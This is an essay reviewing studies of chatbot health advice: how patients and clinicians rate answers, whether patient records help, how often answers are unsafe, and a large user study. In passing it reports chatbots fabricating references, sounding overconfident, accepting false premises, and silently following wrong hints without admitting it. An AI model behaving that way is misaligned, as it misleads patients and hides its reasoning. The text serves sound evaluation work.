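People say they trust chatbots less with treatment even before they read an answer. When Nov and colleagues surveyed 392 US adults in January 2023, average trust was 3.94 out of 5 for logistical questions, such as scheduling, and 3.52 for preventive care, but 2.90 for diagnostic advice and 2.89 for treatment advice. These scores measure attitudes towards chatbots in general. They only partly match the Chinese patients' ratings, because the people surveyed trusted a chatbot's advice about symptoms as little as its treatment advice.

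Most other studies that split results by type of question used clinicians as raters. In some of them, answers to treatment questions scored badly even when the questions were completely general. Ardelt, Schiffelholz and colleagues (2026), in *Publicly Accessible Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions About Spondylodiscitis*, put ten questions about this spinal infection to GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini. Seven spine surgeons gave the answers average scores of 2.7 for treatment, 2.9 for prognosis and 3.4 for complications. The paper reports these scores out of 5, but the surgeons used a scale with four levels. The differences are weak evidence because each question had only three answers. The study also can't show whether personal history affects the scores, because none of the questions included any.

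*Assessing the Accuracy and Readability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Responses* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers about treating cancers of the oesophagus and stomach were generally less accurate than their answers about definitions or about managing the disease. The researchers suggest that definitions and management are fairly standard, while treatment depends on new evidence and on the patient. New guidelines can improve a chatbot's general answers about treatment, but they don't supply details about an individual patient, such as the stage of their cancer.

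Questions phrased in the first person can also get the most accurate answers. In *Physician Perspectives on ChatGPT-4o as a Patient Resource for Abdominal Cancer Surgeries* (Lindsay, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026), seven surgeons rated answers to 28 questions. Answers to general questions about stages and treatments had the lowest average accuracy, 3.29 out of 5, and answers to questions about problems around the time of surgery had the highest, 3.83. In one of the surgery questions, a patient who has just had a cancer operation asks what to do about a burning feeling when urinating.

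This result is less surprising than it looks, because almost anyone with that symptom after an operation should contact the surgical team, so a chatbot can answer well without knowing much about the person. The stages and treatments of pancreatic cancer take far more explaining. Comparing these two groups would mostly measure how hard the questions were. It is better to code questions by whether the correct answer depends on the patient's history, as described earlier, and to have clinicians rate each question's difficulty before anyone sees the answers.

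Difficulty also depends on how much good information a chatbot has to learn from. *Quality of ChatGPT-Generated Responses to Common Patient Questions About Peripheral Nerve Stimulation* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.0 on questions about devices that treat pain by stimulating nerves. Clinicians gave lower and more variable ratings to answers about implanting the device than to answers about how it works or what to expect. The researchers point out that public sources contain less detail about implantation. Unsettled evidence may cause similar problems. According to *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (2026), an earlier study by Kusunose and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was 80% accurate on questions about guidelines for high blood pressure, but only 36% accurate where the evidence was weaker.

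In the German study of medicine questions by Krichevsky and colleagues, 68 of the 70 questions concerned a particular patient, which leaves too few general questions for a comparison. Health professionals asked the questions, and the study contains no lay ratings, since even the "beginner" among the three raters was a doctor with one year's experience. Some of the worst errors did not depend on the patient, so a fuller patient history would not have prevented them. For example, ChatGPT described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller, and tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative.

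Whether a chatbot is judged better or worse can also depend on what it is compared with. It can be more useful than a web search for an individual question but less trustworthy than the patient's own oncologist. In *Assessing the Accuracy, Completeness, and Reference Quality of GPT-4 and Google* (2026), physicians compared GPT-4's answers with material found through Google for people newly diagnosed with a gynaecological cancer. They rated GPT-4 higher, and their most common complaint about the Google material was that it wasn't specific to the patient's cancer, stage or treatment options.

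Patients' views are scarce in this research. *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information* (Pal, Wangmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of chatbots as a source of information for the public and found only three that involved patients. Tests of newer models still rely heavily on clinicians. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared three systems' draft replies to 51 patient messages. The systems differed most in completeness and empathy, and less in correctness. Similarly, the largest differences between chatbot and physician in the Chinese study were in qualities other than accuracy.

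### Why patients may trust treatment answers less

Bai and colleagues think missing information may be one reason for the chatbot's errors. New patients usually gave a full history in their messages, but existing patients often didn't, because their oncologist already had it. Suppose the woman with the sore knee writes to her own doctor, "Can I take ibuprofen for two weeks?" Her doctor knows she takes lisinopril and a diuretic, but a chatbot that sees only her message doesn't, so its answer will probably be too general. If missing history explains the gap in trust, the gap should be larger for existing patients than for new ones. Bai and colleagues had data on both groups but don't report the results separately.

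A doctor can also ask for missing information. *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (2026) found that physicians' first replies to health questions often consisted of questions, whereas chatbots usually gave a ranked list of explanations and only sometimes asked for more detail. In the Chinese study, the chatbot received what the patient had written to the physician but not the physician's questions, so a reply such as "yes, since Tuesday" might have reached it without context. It also couldn't get answers to any questions of its own. Some chatbots now ask for context before they answer, which this kind of test can't measure.

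Outdated guidelines are a weaker explanation. Bai and colleagues attribute only a small number of errors to them. Most patients also wouldn't know that a recommendation was two years old, so outdated advice could hardly explain a 43-point gap in their trust. It could still matter a great deal for safety.

Hedging may explain why patients and oncologists disagreed about completeness. The oncologists called 97.6% of the chatbot's decision answers fully complete, while patients rated 35% of them less than moderately complete. Trained coders in the study by Ruben and colleagues found ChatGPT's language less directive than physicians'. When a patient asks which treatment to choose, a balanced list of options may look complete to an oncologist but leave the patient without an answer. The editing may have made this worse, because "discuss this with your oncologist before your next cycle" could have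 been the only next step in an answer.

Finally, the physicians may have had an advantage because they already knew many of the patients. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools* (2026), all the participants said they would rather get medical advice about their cancer from a health professional than from a chatbot, and one explained that professionals know more about "what's going on with me personally". The patient raters in the Chinese study didn't know the physicians whose replies they read, so any advantage had to come from the text. A physician who knew the patient could write "this is what happened after your last cycle", and a rater would reasonably trust that more than a general account of side effects.

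The raters may also have recognised the chatbot's style. Bai and colleagues do not report checking whether raters could identify the source. If patients guessed which replies came from a chatbot, the low trust in chatbots' treatment advice that Nov and colleagues measured could have lowered the scores for those replies, regardless of their quality.

### Giving the patient's record to one group

*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, a Google study, tested how access to a patient's history affects a chatbot's answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 2,257 questions three times: with no record, with a basic summary of the person's conditions and medicines, and with full clinical notes. Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions for helpfulness, on a scale from −1 to 1.

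| Source of the question | No record | Basic summary | Full notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web searches (22 questions) | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Chatbot question templates (27) | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Patients' calls to their care team (46) | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| All (95) | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

A basic summary made the answers clearly more helpful, and the clinicians detected no further improvement with full notes. More surprisingly, answers to the web searches, the most general questions, improved at least as much with the summary as answers to the patients' calls did.

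This is probably because the researchers matched each search question with a person who could plausibly have asked it, and the raters could read that person's record. A general question can become a personal one when the rater knows who is asking. For example, the researchers matched "What is the clinical significance of tachycardia?" with a 16-year-old who had a persistently fast heart rate, weight loss and fatigue. The answer written without her record explained the term and listed possible causes, and was rated "slightly helpful". The answer written with her full record connected her heart rate with her other symptoms and the tests her doctor had ordered, and was rated "extremely helpful".

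Clinicians rated the answers' agreement with medical consensus about the same without the record (0.92), with the summary (0.94) and with full notes (0.91). The general answers were already mostly correct, and the record made them more relevant. The Chinese study may have found something similar, as patients trusted the chatbot less on treatment decisions but its error rate did not rise.

The experiment compared the model's answers when it received only the question with its answers when it also received a record and instructions to answer directly, explain its reasoning and be empathetic. The researchers found that instructions alone made only a modest difference, but others could easily run a cleaner test by using the same instructions with and without a record.

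Giving a chatbot a patient's record can also introduce errors. When a user asked how to treat skin redness, Gemini considered only causes that appeared in the record and did not clearly advise the user to see a doctor. In other answers, it treated discontinued medicines as current. Clinicians therefore need to check answers written with a record for new mistakes as well as improvements.

In *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs in Patients*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with patients in a small South Korean trial. They randomly assigned 45 people on dialysis to one of two chatbots or to usual care for four weeks. Both chatbots used GPT-4o and the same kidney guidelines, but only one had the patient's test results, conditions and medicines. When asked whether bananas were safe, the general version said that people with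 kidney disease should limit them. The personalised version asked for the patient's potassium level and, when it was high, advised avoiding bananas and suggested alternatives.

At the end, participants scored how much they still needed information about their medicines and about diet, from 1 (none) to 5 (urgent). For each topic, the average was 2.93 with the personalised chatbot and 3.86 with the general one. Both differences were significant after adjusting for participants' initial needs, but neither chatbot was significantly better than usual care.

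Patients trusted the personalised chatbot no more than the general one, with average trust scores of 3.57 and 3.86 out of 5. With 14 people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 0.2, which rules out a large gain in trust but not a small one. Some people using the general chatbot also typed in their own history, which would have made the two groups more alike. The personalised chatbot could ask for missing results and checked its answers against safety rules, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the benefit came from the patient data alone.

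*Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, which tested a more recent model, illustrates the same difficulty. In July 2026, the breast cancer researchers gave GPT-5.5 a standard set of clinical details for each case and let it search the web. This is a realistic way to use the model, but it removes two possible causes of bad advice at once, missing history and outdated guidelines. A study of causes has to change one thing at a time:

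| Possible cause | What to change | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing history | Give the chatbot the patient's record | Scores rise, mainly on treatment questions |
| No follow-up question | Let the chatbot ask questions, with replies based on the record | Scores rise almost as much as they do with the record |
| Outdated guidelines | Give the chatbot current guidelines | Clinicians find fewer errors, but lay ratings change little |
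| Hedging | Have a clinician write a firmer version of the same advice | Lay ratings rise, but accuracy doesn't |
| A physician who knows the patient | Add replies from a physician who sees only the message | This physician also scores below the patient's own |

The extra physician is probably the most useful addition. If an oncologist who has never met the patient also gets low trust scores, the gap comes more from not knowing the patient than from being a chatbot. Giving that oncologist the patient's record would show how much of the advantage of knowing the patient comes from information a chatbot could also have.

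Half the lay raters should see the patient's record, and the other half only the message. If only the raters who see the lisinopril and the diuretic in the record score the general answer about ibuprofen lower, a patient who doesn't know that these drugs matter probably wouldn't notice the problem either. After scoring, all the raters should guess the source of each answer so the researchers can check whether distrust of chatbots affected the results.

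The analysis should test whether the record helps more with treatment questions than with general ones. Suppose it raises the share of answers that people find at least moderately trustworthy from 51% to 71% for treatment questions, and from 78% to 83% for general questions. The gains are 20 and 5 points, so the difference to detect is 15 points. The formula used earlier for comparing two proportions extends to four groups:

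n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)] / 0.15²

By this calculation, 80% power requires about 270 independent ratings in each group, or nearly 1,100 in total. Adding current guidelines or firmer wording would require more groups. An evaluator with a limited budget should start with the record, because the Google and South Korean results suggest that it makes a difference.

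## Checking whether a highly rated answer misleads

In the Chinese cancer study, patients distrusted the chatbot's treatment advice even though oncologists found few errors in it. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous, because patients may act on a harmful answer that they like. Researchers can look for it by having lay people and experts judge the same answers. Four studies have done this, and none suggests that lay ratings can replace a clinician's check.

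### Whether lay people notice bad answers

The German study *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* used 100 questions from a public medical forum. Sixty-four patients from a hospital and local practices rated answers by GPT-4 and by the forum's doctors, and each answer received 20 ratings. The patients gave GPT-4's answers an average of 4.04 out of 5 and the doctors' answers 2.98 when asked whether the answer would have helped them. Three specialists in each field rated the same answers and marked any that contained potentially harmful advice.

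At least one specialist flagged 16 of ChatGPT's 100 answers. The specialists rated these less useful than the rest (3.93 against 4.59), but the patients' ratings did not differ. This may be because spotting a problem could take specialist knowledge, such as knowing that gallstones larger than 3 cm are more likely to lead to cancer.

The specialists didn't agree much either. Two of the three flagged the same answer only once, and no answer was flagged by all three. They also scored the answers they had flagged, so their lower scores for those answers were to be expected. With only 16 flagged answers, the study could have missed a small drop in the patients' ratings.

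In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took questions from HealthTap, a service where doctors answer patients online. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered 150 of them. Four physicians judged the answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. Ninety-six people recruited online each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

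| Answers | Judged valid | Trust (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rejected 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones. If the sampled answers were typical of all 150, about 42% of the GPT-3 answers that a lay person called valid would have been low-accuracy, compared with 44% of GPT-3 answers overall. A lay person's approval was therefore almost no evidence of accuracy. Rejection was better evidence of low accuracy, because about two-thirds of the rejected answers would have been low-accuracy, but participants rejected fewer than one in ten GPT-3 answers.

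The answers in all three groups averaged 40 to 47 words, so length doesn't explain why participants preferred GPT-3 to the doctors, but they found the doctors' answers harder to understand. The main weakness is the low-accuracy label. An answer could get it with one "yes" and three "maybes" from the physicians, so some of the low-accuracy answers that participants accepted may have been only incomplete. Participants were also imagining that they had the problem, and GPT-3 is long out of date.

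*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 30 posts from a Reddit medical forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
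| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay raters: clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay raters: easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Lay raters: trustworthy | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Afolabi and colleagues describe the lay ratings as uniformly favourable, with little separation between models, which is true for trust but not for clear steps. On clear steps, the lay raters separated the models well and ranked them in the same order as the physicians did for accuracy. They reversed that order when rating ease of understanding.

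The same conflict appeared within ChatGPT's answers. The more accurate and complete the physicians found an answer, the more difficult lay raters tended to rate it (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38). The other two models' answers did not show this pattern. The paper reports 45 such correlations. Eight were significant, and about two would be expected to reach significance by chance, so the two negative ones need confirming.

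Unreliable ratings also make any real agreement between the groups look weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of lay ratings × reliability of physicians' ratings)

The reliabilities were about 0.50 and 0.49, so even perfect underlying agreement would produce a correlation of only about 0.5, or perhaps somewhat more. For Gemini, the correlation between lay trust and physician-rated accuracy was 0.47, close to that maximum. Correlations between lay trust and potential harm ranged from −0.34 to −0.01, and none was significant. Lay people may have trusted the riskier answers slightly less, but a sample of ten raters with an average age of about 25 is not enough to establish this.

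*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) studied emotional support and, unlike the other three studies, told its lay raters what to look for. GPT-5.6 replied to distressed Reddit posts in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. The researchers were interested in "endorsement", which includes agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral judgement of other people. They gave 94 US adults a list of nine behaviours, and about three people rated each of 90 replies.

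Two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the replies and agreed on 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of lay raters caught 18 of them, or 60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. When both annotators judged a type of endorsement absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although the friend agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often.

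Endorsement is not a medical error, and it can be right to agree with someone who has been treated badly. The annotators agreed only modestly on endorsement (kappa 0.40). Still, lay raters who were given a definition caught more than half the cases of a subtle problem. This supports asking lay raters about specific features of an answer, as the item set for the ibuprofen question does.

### How often clinicians find unsafe answers

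*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four chatbots on 222 primary care questions in late 2024. The questions came from search engine suggestions, and all asked for advice, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" Fifteen physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer "problematic" if it fell below what a specialist would write, and also "unsafe" if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

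Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of problematic answers, at 21.6%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash (27.5%), GPT-4o (31.5%) and Llama (43.2%). Unsafe answers ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o. All four chatbots gave acceptable answers to 80 of the questions, and all four failed on nine, including "What should you do when you're pregnant and you bleed?"

The most common problem was not asking about the patient's history. When asked how to get mucus out of a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water, soup and herbal tea. This is reasonable for a six-year-old, but water can kill a young baby. Many of these questions would count as "unclear" under the coding steps described earlier.

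Only one physician judged each answer, so some of the flags may reflect that physician's personal view. The study also has no human answers for comparison. Draelos and colleagues think that physicians' rate of unsafe answers is probably far below 5%, but other studies suggest that the rate depends on the setting. In the cancer message study, oncologists judged 1.5% to 3.6% of physicians' answers potentially harmful. In the German study, specialists judged forum doctors' answers potentially harmful in 16.6% of their ratings.

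An audit in *BMJ Open* produced a much higher figure. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions to each of five chatbots, and two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). But the questions covered topics prone to misinformation, and the researchers deliberately pushed the chatbots towards bad advice, according to PsyPost's *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*. The audit therefore doesn't show how often ordinary questions get bad answers.

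Both studies tested models that are now nearly two years old or older, so their figures can't be taken as the rate for today's chatbots. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (November 2026) put 11 questions about a wrist injury to four current chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement: four from Copilot, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. No answer met the criterion for potential harm. This is encouraging, but with only 44 answers, the true rate of potentially harmful answers could still be as high as about 7%. Questions about a wrist injury also give a chatbot fewer chances to do serious harm than questions about bleeding in pregnancy.

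### How answers mislead

Some answers contain a plainly false statement. When someone asked about breastfeeding with herpes, Gemini suggested expressing milk from the affected breast and giving it to the baby, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. Answers can also include invented references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that 18% to 50% of ChatGPT's references and 10% to 58% of DeepSeek's were fabricated. Claude gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. Lay raters may therefore give an answer credit for citing a source that doesn't exist, so someone has to open the links to check.

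Lay raters probably find a missing warning harder to notice than a false statement, because everything in the answer can be true. Llama told a parent to ask a suicidal child directly about any plans, but didn't advise going to an emergency department if the child said yes. Physicians found important information missing from 18% to 22% of each chatbot's answers. O'Donnell reported in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that general disclaimers are also becoming rarer. Restoring them would do little for the parent in the Llama example, who needed to know when to take the child to hospital.

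An answer whose facts are accurate can also mislead by sounding too certain. GPT-4o listed signs of heartburn in a way that implied the heart was unlikely to be the cause, although it had no information about the person. HealthDay's *AI health advice could do more harm than good study warns* reports that answers in the *BMJ Open* audit were often confident but lacked important caveats. Lay raters may well prefer such answers, since hedging was one possible reason cancer patients found the chatbot's treatment advice incomplete.

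A chatbot can also accept a false premise, and a rater who shares the mistaken belief has no reason to object. When asked about a swallowed penny, GPT-4o assumed the object was a penny. But a parent may have mistaken a button battery for a penny, and a battery needs urgent removal. beSpacific's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) reports that when researchers in the audit asked which alternative clinics can successfully treat cancer, the chatbots never suggested that this might be the wrong question.

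Afolabi and colleagues measured how much a wrong suggestion lowers a model's accuracy. They gave three models 100 medical exam questions and then repeated them with a hint naming a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 91% to 26%, Claude's from 89% to 20% and Gemini's from 87% to 13%. ChatGPT and Gemini never acknowledged using the hint, while Claude did so about half the time. An explicit hint in an exam is stronger than a patient's passing remark, and newer models may be less affected. But evaluators can easily adapt the method by asking each question with and without a mistaken belief. For the knee question, they could add "I know ibuprofen is safe because you can buy it without a prescription."

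Finally, an answer may rely on sources with something to sell. Snyder and colleagues sent 540 queries from five cities to six chatbots, asking whether stem cells can help with autism, Alzheimer's disease or cerebral palsy. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses selling treatments, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). The share was 53% for Llama, 28% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, 8% for DeepSeek, 4% for Claude and 0.8% for Grok. Government and other public institutions accounted for 3.7% of all the links.

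About a sixth of the commercial links went to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism. The researchers think these clinics had published pages about stem cells only to appear in searches. A link to a seller doesn't prove that the answer was wrong, and the published figures describe the sources, not what readers believed. Evaluators should record who owns each cited page, because a lay rater sees only the reference.

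### A case of bromide poisoning

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He was also hallucinating. Worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), he had asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he had replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. Long exposure to bromide, once a common sedative, can cause psychiatric symptoms, a condition called bromism. His laboratory results fitted bromism, but doctors recognised this only once they knew about the bromide, according to Psychiatric Times (2025).

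He kept to the plan for three months, so he presumably thought the answer was helpful. But BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* points out that the medical team could not verify what ChatGPT had told him. He may have applied a correct statement about sodium bromide's non-dietary uses, such as cleaning, to his food. He may also have ignored a warning, or he might have had the same idea after a web search.

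A single case can't show how often chatbots cause harm, or whether they cause more than other sources do. Counting published cases wouldn't give a rate either because, as Draelos and colleagues note, hardly anyone will search a patient's chat history for the cause after a disaster. The case is most useful as a test question, because an evaluator can ask a chatbot what could replace chloride and see whether it asks what the replacement is for.

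### Comparing patients' ratings with clinicians'

The check itself is simple. Clinicians rate for harm the same answers that patients rate for helpfulness, and the evaluator counts how often the two verdicts coincide. It works best in this order:

1. Two clinicians read each question and answer, along with any patient record, without seeing the patients' ratings or each other's.
2. For any answer that worries them, they write down what a reader might wrongly believe or do, how serious the harm could be and how likely it is.
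3. A third clinician settles disagreements by checking the disputed claim against a reliable source.
4. About ten patients rate the same text for helpfulness.

The evaluator has to decide beforehand what counts as unsafe. In the German study, 16% of ChatGPT's answers counted as potentially harmful if one specialist's flag was enough, but only 1% did if two had to agree. Specialists flagged potential harm in about 6% of individual ratings. Any of these three figures would be fair to publish with an explanation.

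Suppose a study has 200 answers and counts one as helpful if most of its patient raters chose "very" or "extremely" helpful. These results are invented:

| | Patients: helpful | Patients: not helpful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: safe | 141 | 39 | 180 |
| Clinicians: unsafe | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 155 | 45 | 200 |

Patients called 14 of the 20 unsafe answers (70%) helpful. This is the best measure of how often they would miss a problem. The same 14 answers are 9% of the 155 that patients found helpful, which is the chance that a highly rated answer is unsafe. They are also 7% of all the answers. A report that gave only the last figure would be accurate, but it would not show that patients approved of most of the unsafe answers.

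Patients called 70% of the unsafe answers helpful, compared with 78% of the safe ones. If patients couldn't detect danger, the two shares would be about equal. The 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from 29 points lower for unsafe answers to 13 points higher, so it's unclear from this study whether patients noticed the danger. The results do show that it's risky to use patients' ratings to decide which answers clinicians should check, because clinicians who read only the 45 answers that patients didn't call helpful would find just 6 of the 20 unsafe ones.

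The number of unsafe answers limits how precisely a study can estimate the 70%. Estimating it to within 10 points takes about 80 unsafe answers, or roughly 800 answers in total if one in ten is unsafe. The clinicians could check all 800 first, and patients could then rate only the 80 unsafe answers and a random 80 of the 720 safe ones.

Each safe answer in that sample stands for nine, so the analysis has to count it nine times. If patients call 56 of the 80 unsafe answers and 62 of the safe ones helpful, the share of helpful answers that are unsafe is 56 / (56 + 62 × 9), or 9%. Without the weighting, it would be 56 of 118, or 47%. The share of unsafe answers that patients called helpful is 56 of 80 and needs no weighting.

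A developer should probably start with the unsafe answers that patients liked, because users are unlikely to complain about them. The 39 safe answers that patients didn't find helpful also need attention. Some will be badly written, but others may be too cautious to be useful.

### What the patient would have done otherwise

A count of unsafe answers doesn't show whether people would be better off without the chatbot. Few of them could have asked a specialist instead. In April 2025, 71% of Americans used search engines to answer health questions, according to Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'*. In the same article, the kidney specialist Heedeok Han says that patients go online because doctors are hard to reach. Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from the German study, whose specialists flagged ChatGPT's answers about a third as often as those of the forum doctors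 whom patients had consulted.

Even a misleading answer can improve on what someone was about to do. The bad ibuprofen answer in the first section recommended the lowest dose that helps and a visit to the doctor after two weeks. That advice might have reduced the risk to the woman with the sore knee if she had been planning to take the maximum dose all month, but it would have increased her risk if she had been planning to ask a pharmacist.

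Too much caution also does harm. On a Johns Hopkins Medicine blog, a hospital doctor describes a patient who got a dramatic recommendation from a chatbot because of a mildly abnormal test result. The advice was wrong for that patient, but it also led the patient to look at the results and ask about them. Some flags in the German study were for recommending too much testing or treatment. A cautious answer can also leave someone in pain, as the careful reply about ibuprofen might.

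To take this into account, an evaluator can have clinicians and patients also rate the top search result for the same question, with the web address and layout removed, and draw up the same table for both sources. If 10% of the chatbot's answers and 15% of the web pages were unsafe, the chatbot would be the safer choice for people who would otherwise search. It would still need fixing, particularly if patients liked more of its unsafe answers than of the unsafe web pages. Learning what people would do with no answer at all is harder and requires asking them about their plans before and after they use the chatbot.

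Clinicians should also record harm from needless alarm, treatment or delay separately from harm from a missing warning. Otherwise, a chatbot that replied "ask your doctor" to all 200 questions could get a perfect safety score.

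## Testing answers in conversation and in daily use

The checks described so far start with a written question and a finished answer. In daily use, a person has to decide what to type, make sense of the reply and then act. The woman with the sore knee, for example, might not mention her blood pressure tablets because she sees no connection. Raters who saw only the text of that exchange would probably approve a reply that could harm her.

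The right advice can also change during a conversation. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on how soon to seek care, gives an example in which the user needs emergency help if they later report weakness on one side of the body, but might need only brief self-care advice if they had just skipped a meal and recovered quickly. Judging the first reply properly requires knowing what comes next, so some tests need to include people.

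### What 1,298 people did with three chatbots

In the largest test of this kind for which both the models' and the users' accuracy are known, an Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). The team randomly assigned 340 people to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers) and 301 to a control group. Control participants could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the NHS website.

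Each person received up to two of ten invented scenarios and imagined being the patient. The conditions ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. The descriptions included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered. They then answered two questions:

- Which service do you need: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance?
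- Which medical conditions did you consider relevant to that choice?

Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario. Four others, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it named any of them. The researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the models.

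| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average of three) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The 47% comes from The Decoder's report of the study. The chatbots left people worse at naming a relevant condition and no better at choosing a service. With 600 responses per group, the study could rule out a large benefit for the choice of service, but it could have missed a real difference of up to about seven points. The models' own advice was also part of the problem, since someone who copied the average model's answer would have chosen the wrong service 44% of the time.

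### Where the information went missing

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they received the full scenario. Even when a chatbot did mention one, at most half of the people included it in their final answer.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message left out important facts, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. One user with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), Bean says doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention.

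Two people given the brain-bleed scenario each told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The chatbot told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is one of the main warning signs of this kind of bleed. Bean and colleagues present the different advice as inconsistency, but it may have been justified. Even so, the first person had reported enough for a careful doctor to ask how the headache began.

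The second loss happened when people chose between suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One person trusted the chatbot because it "seemed pretty confident".

People who used GPT-4o were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes. GPT-4o would therefore have looked successful in a study that measured only satisfaction.

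### Cheaper tests did not predict the failures

Testing with people is slow, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two common substitutes would have revealed the same problems. The first was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 about the conditions in the ten scenarios. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly. Across scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely unrelated.

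The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which played a patient with no medical knowledge, consulted one of the three chatbots and then answered the two questions. These simulated patients chose the right service in 57% of 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 61%, both better than real people. Their choices of service were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right service or none did.

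Simulated patients' scores were too high, and they were also of little use to a developer trying to identify the hard scenarios. For the choice of service, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on a scenario, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. In the University of Oxford (2026) announcement, Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, compared testing with diverse, real users to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass.

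### Older models and acted scenarios

OpenAI told Riddle that the Oxford study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. This is a fair objection to using 34.5% as an estimate for current chatbots. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared answers from several models with answers by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant missed fewer warning signs, and less often failed to ask for context it needed, than the physicians who wrote answers or the older models.

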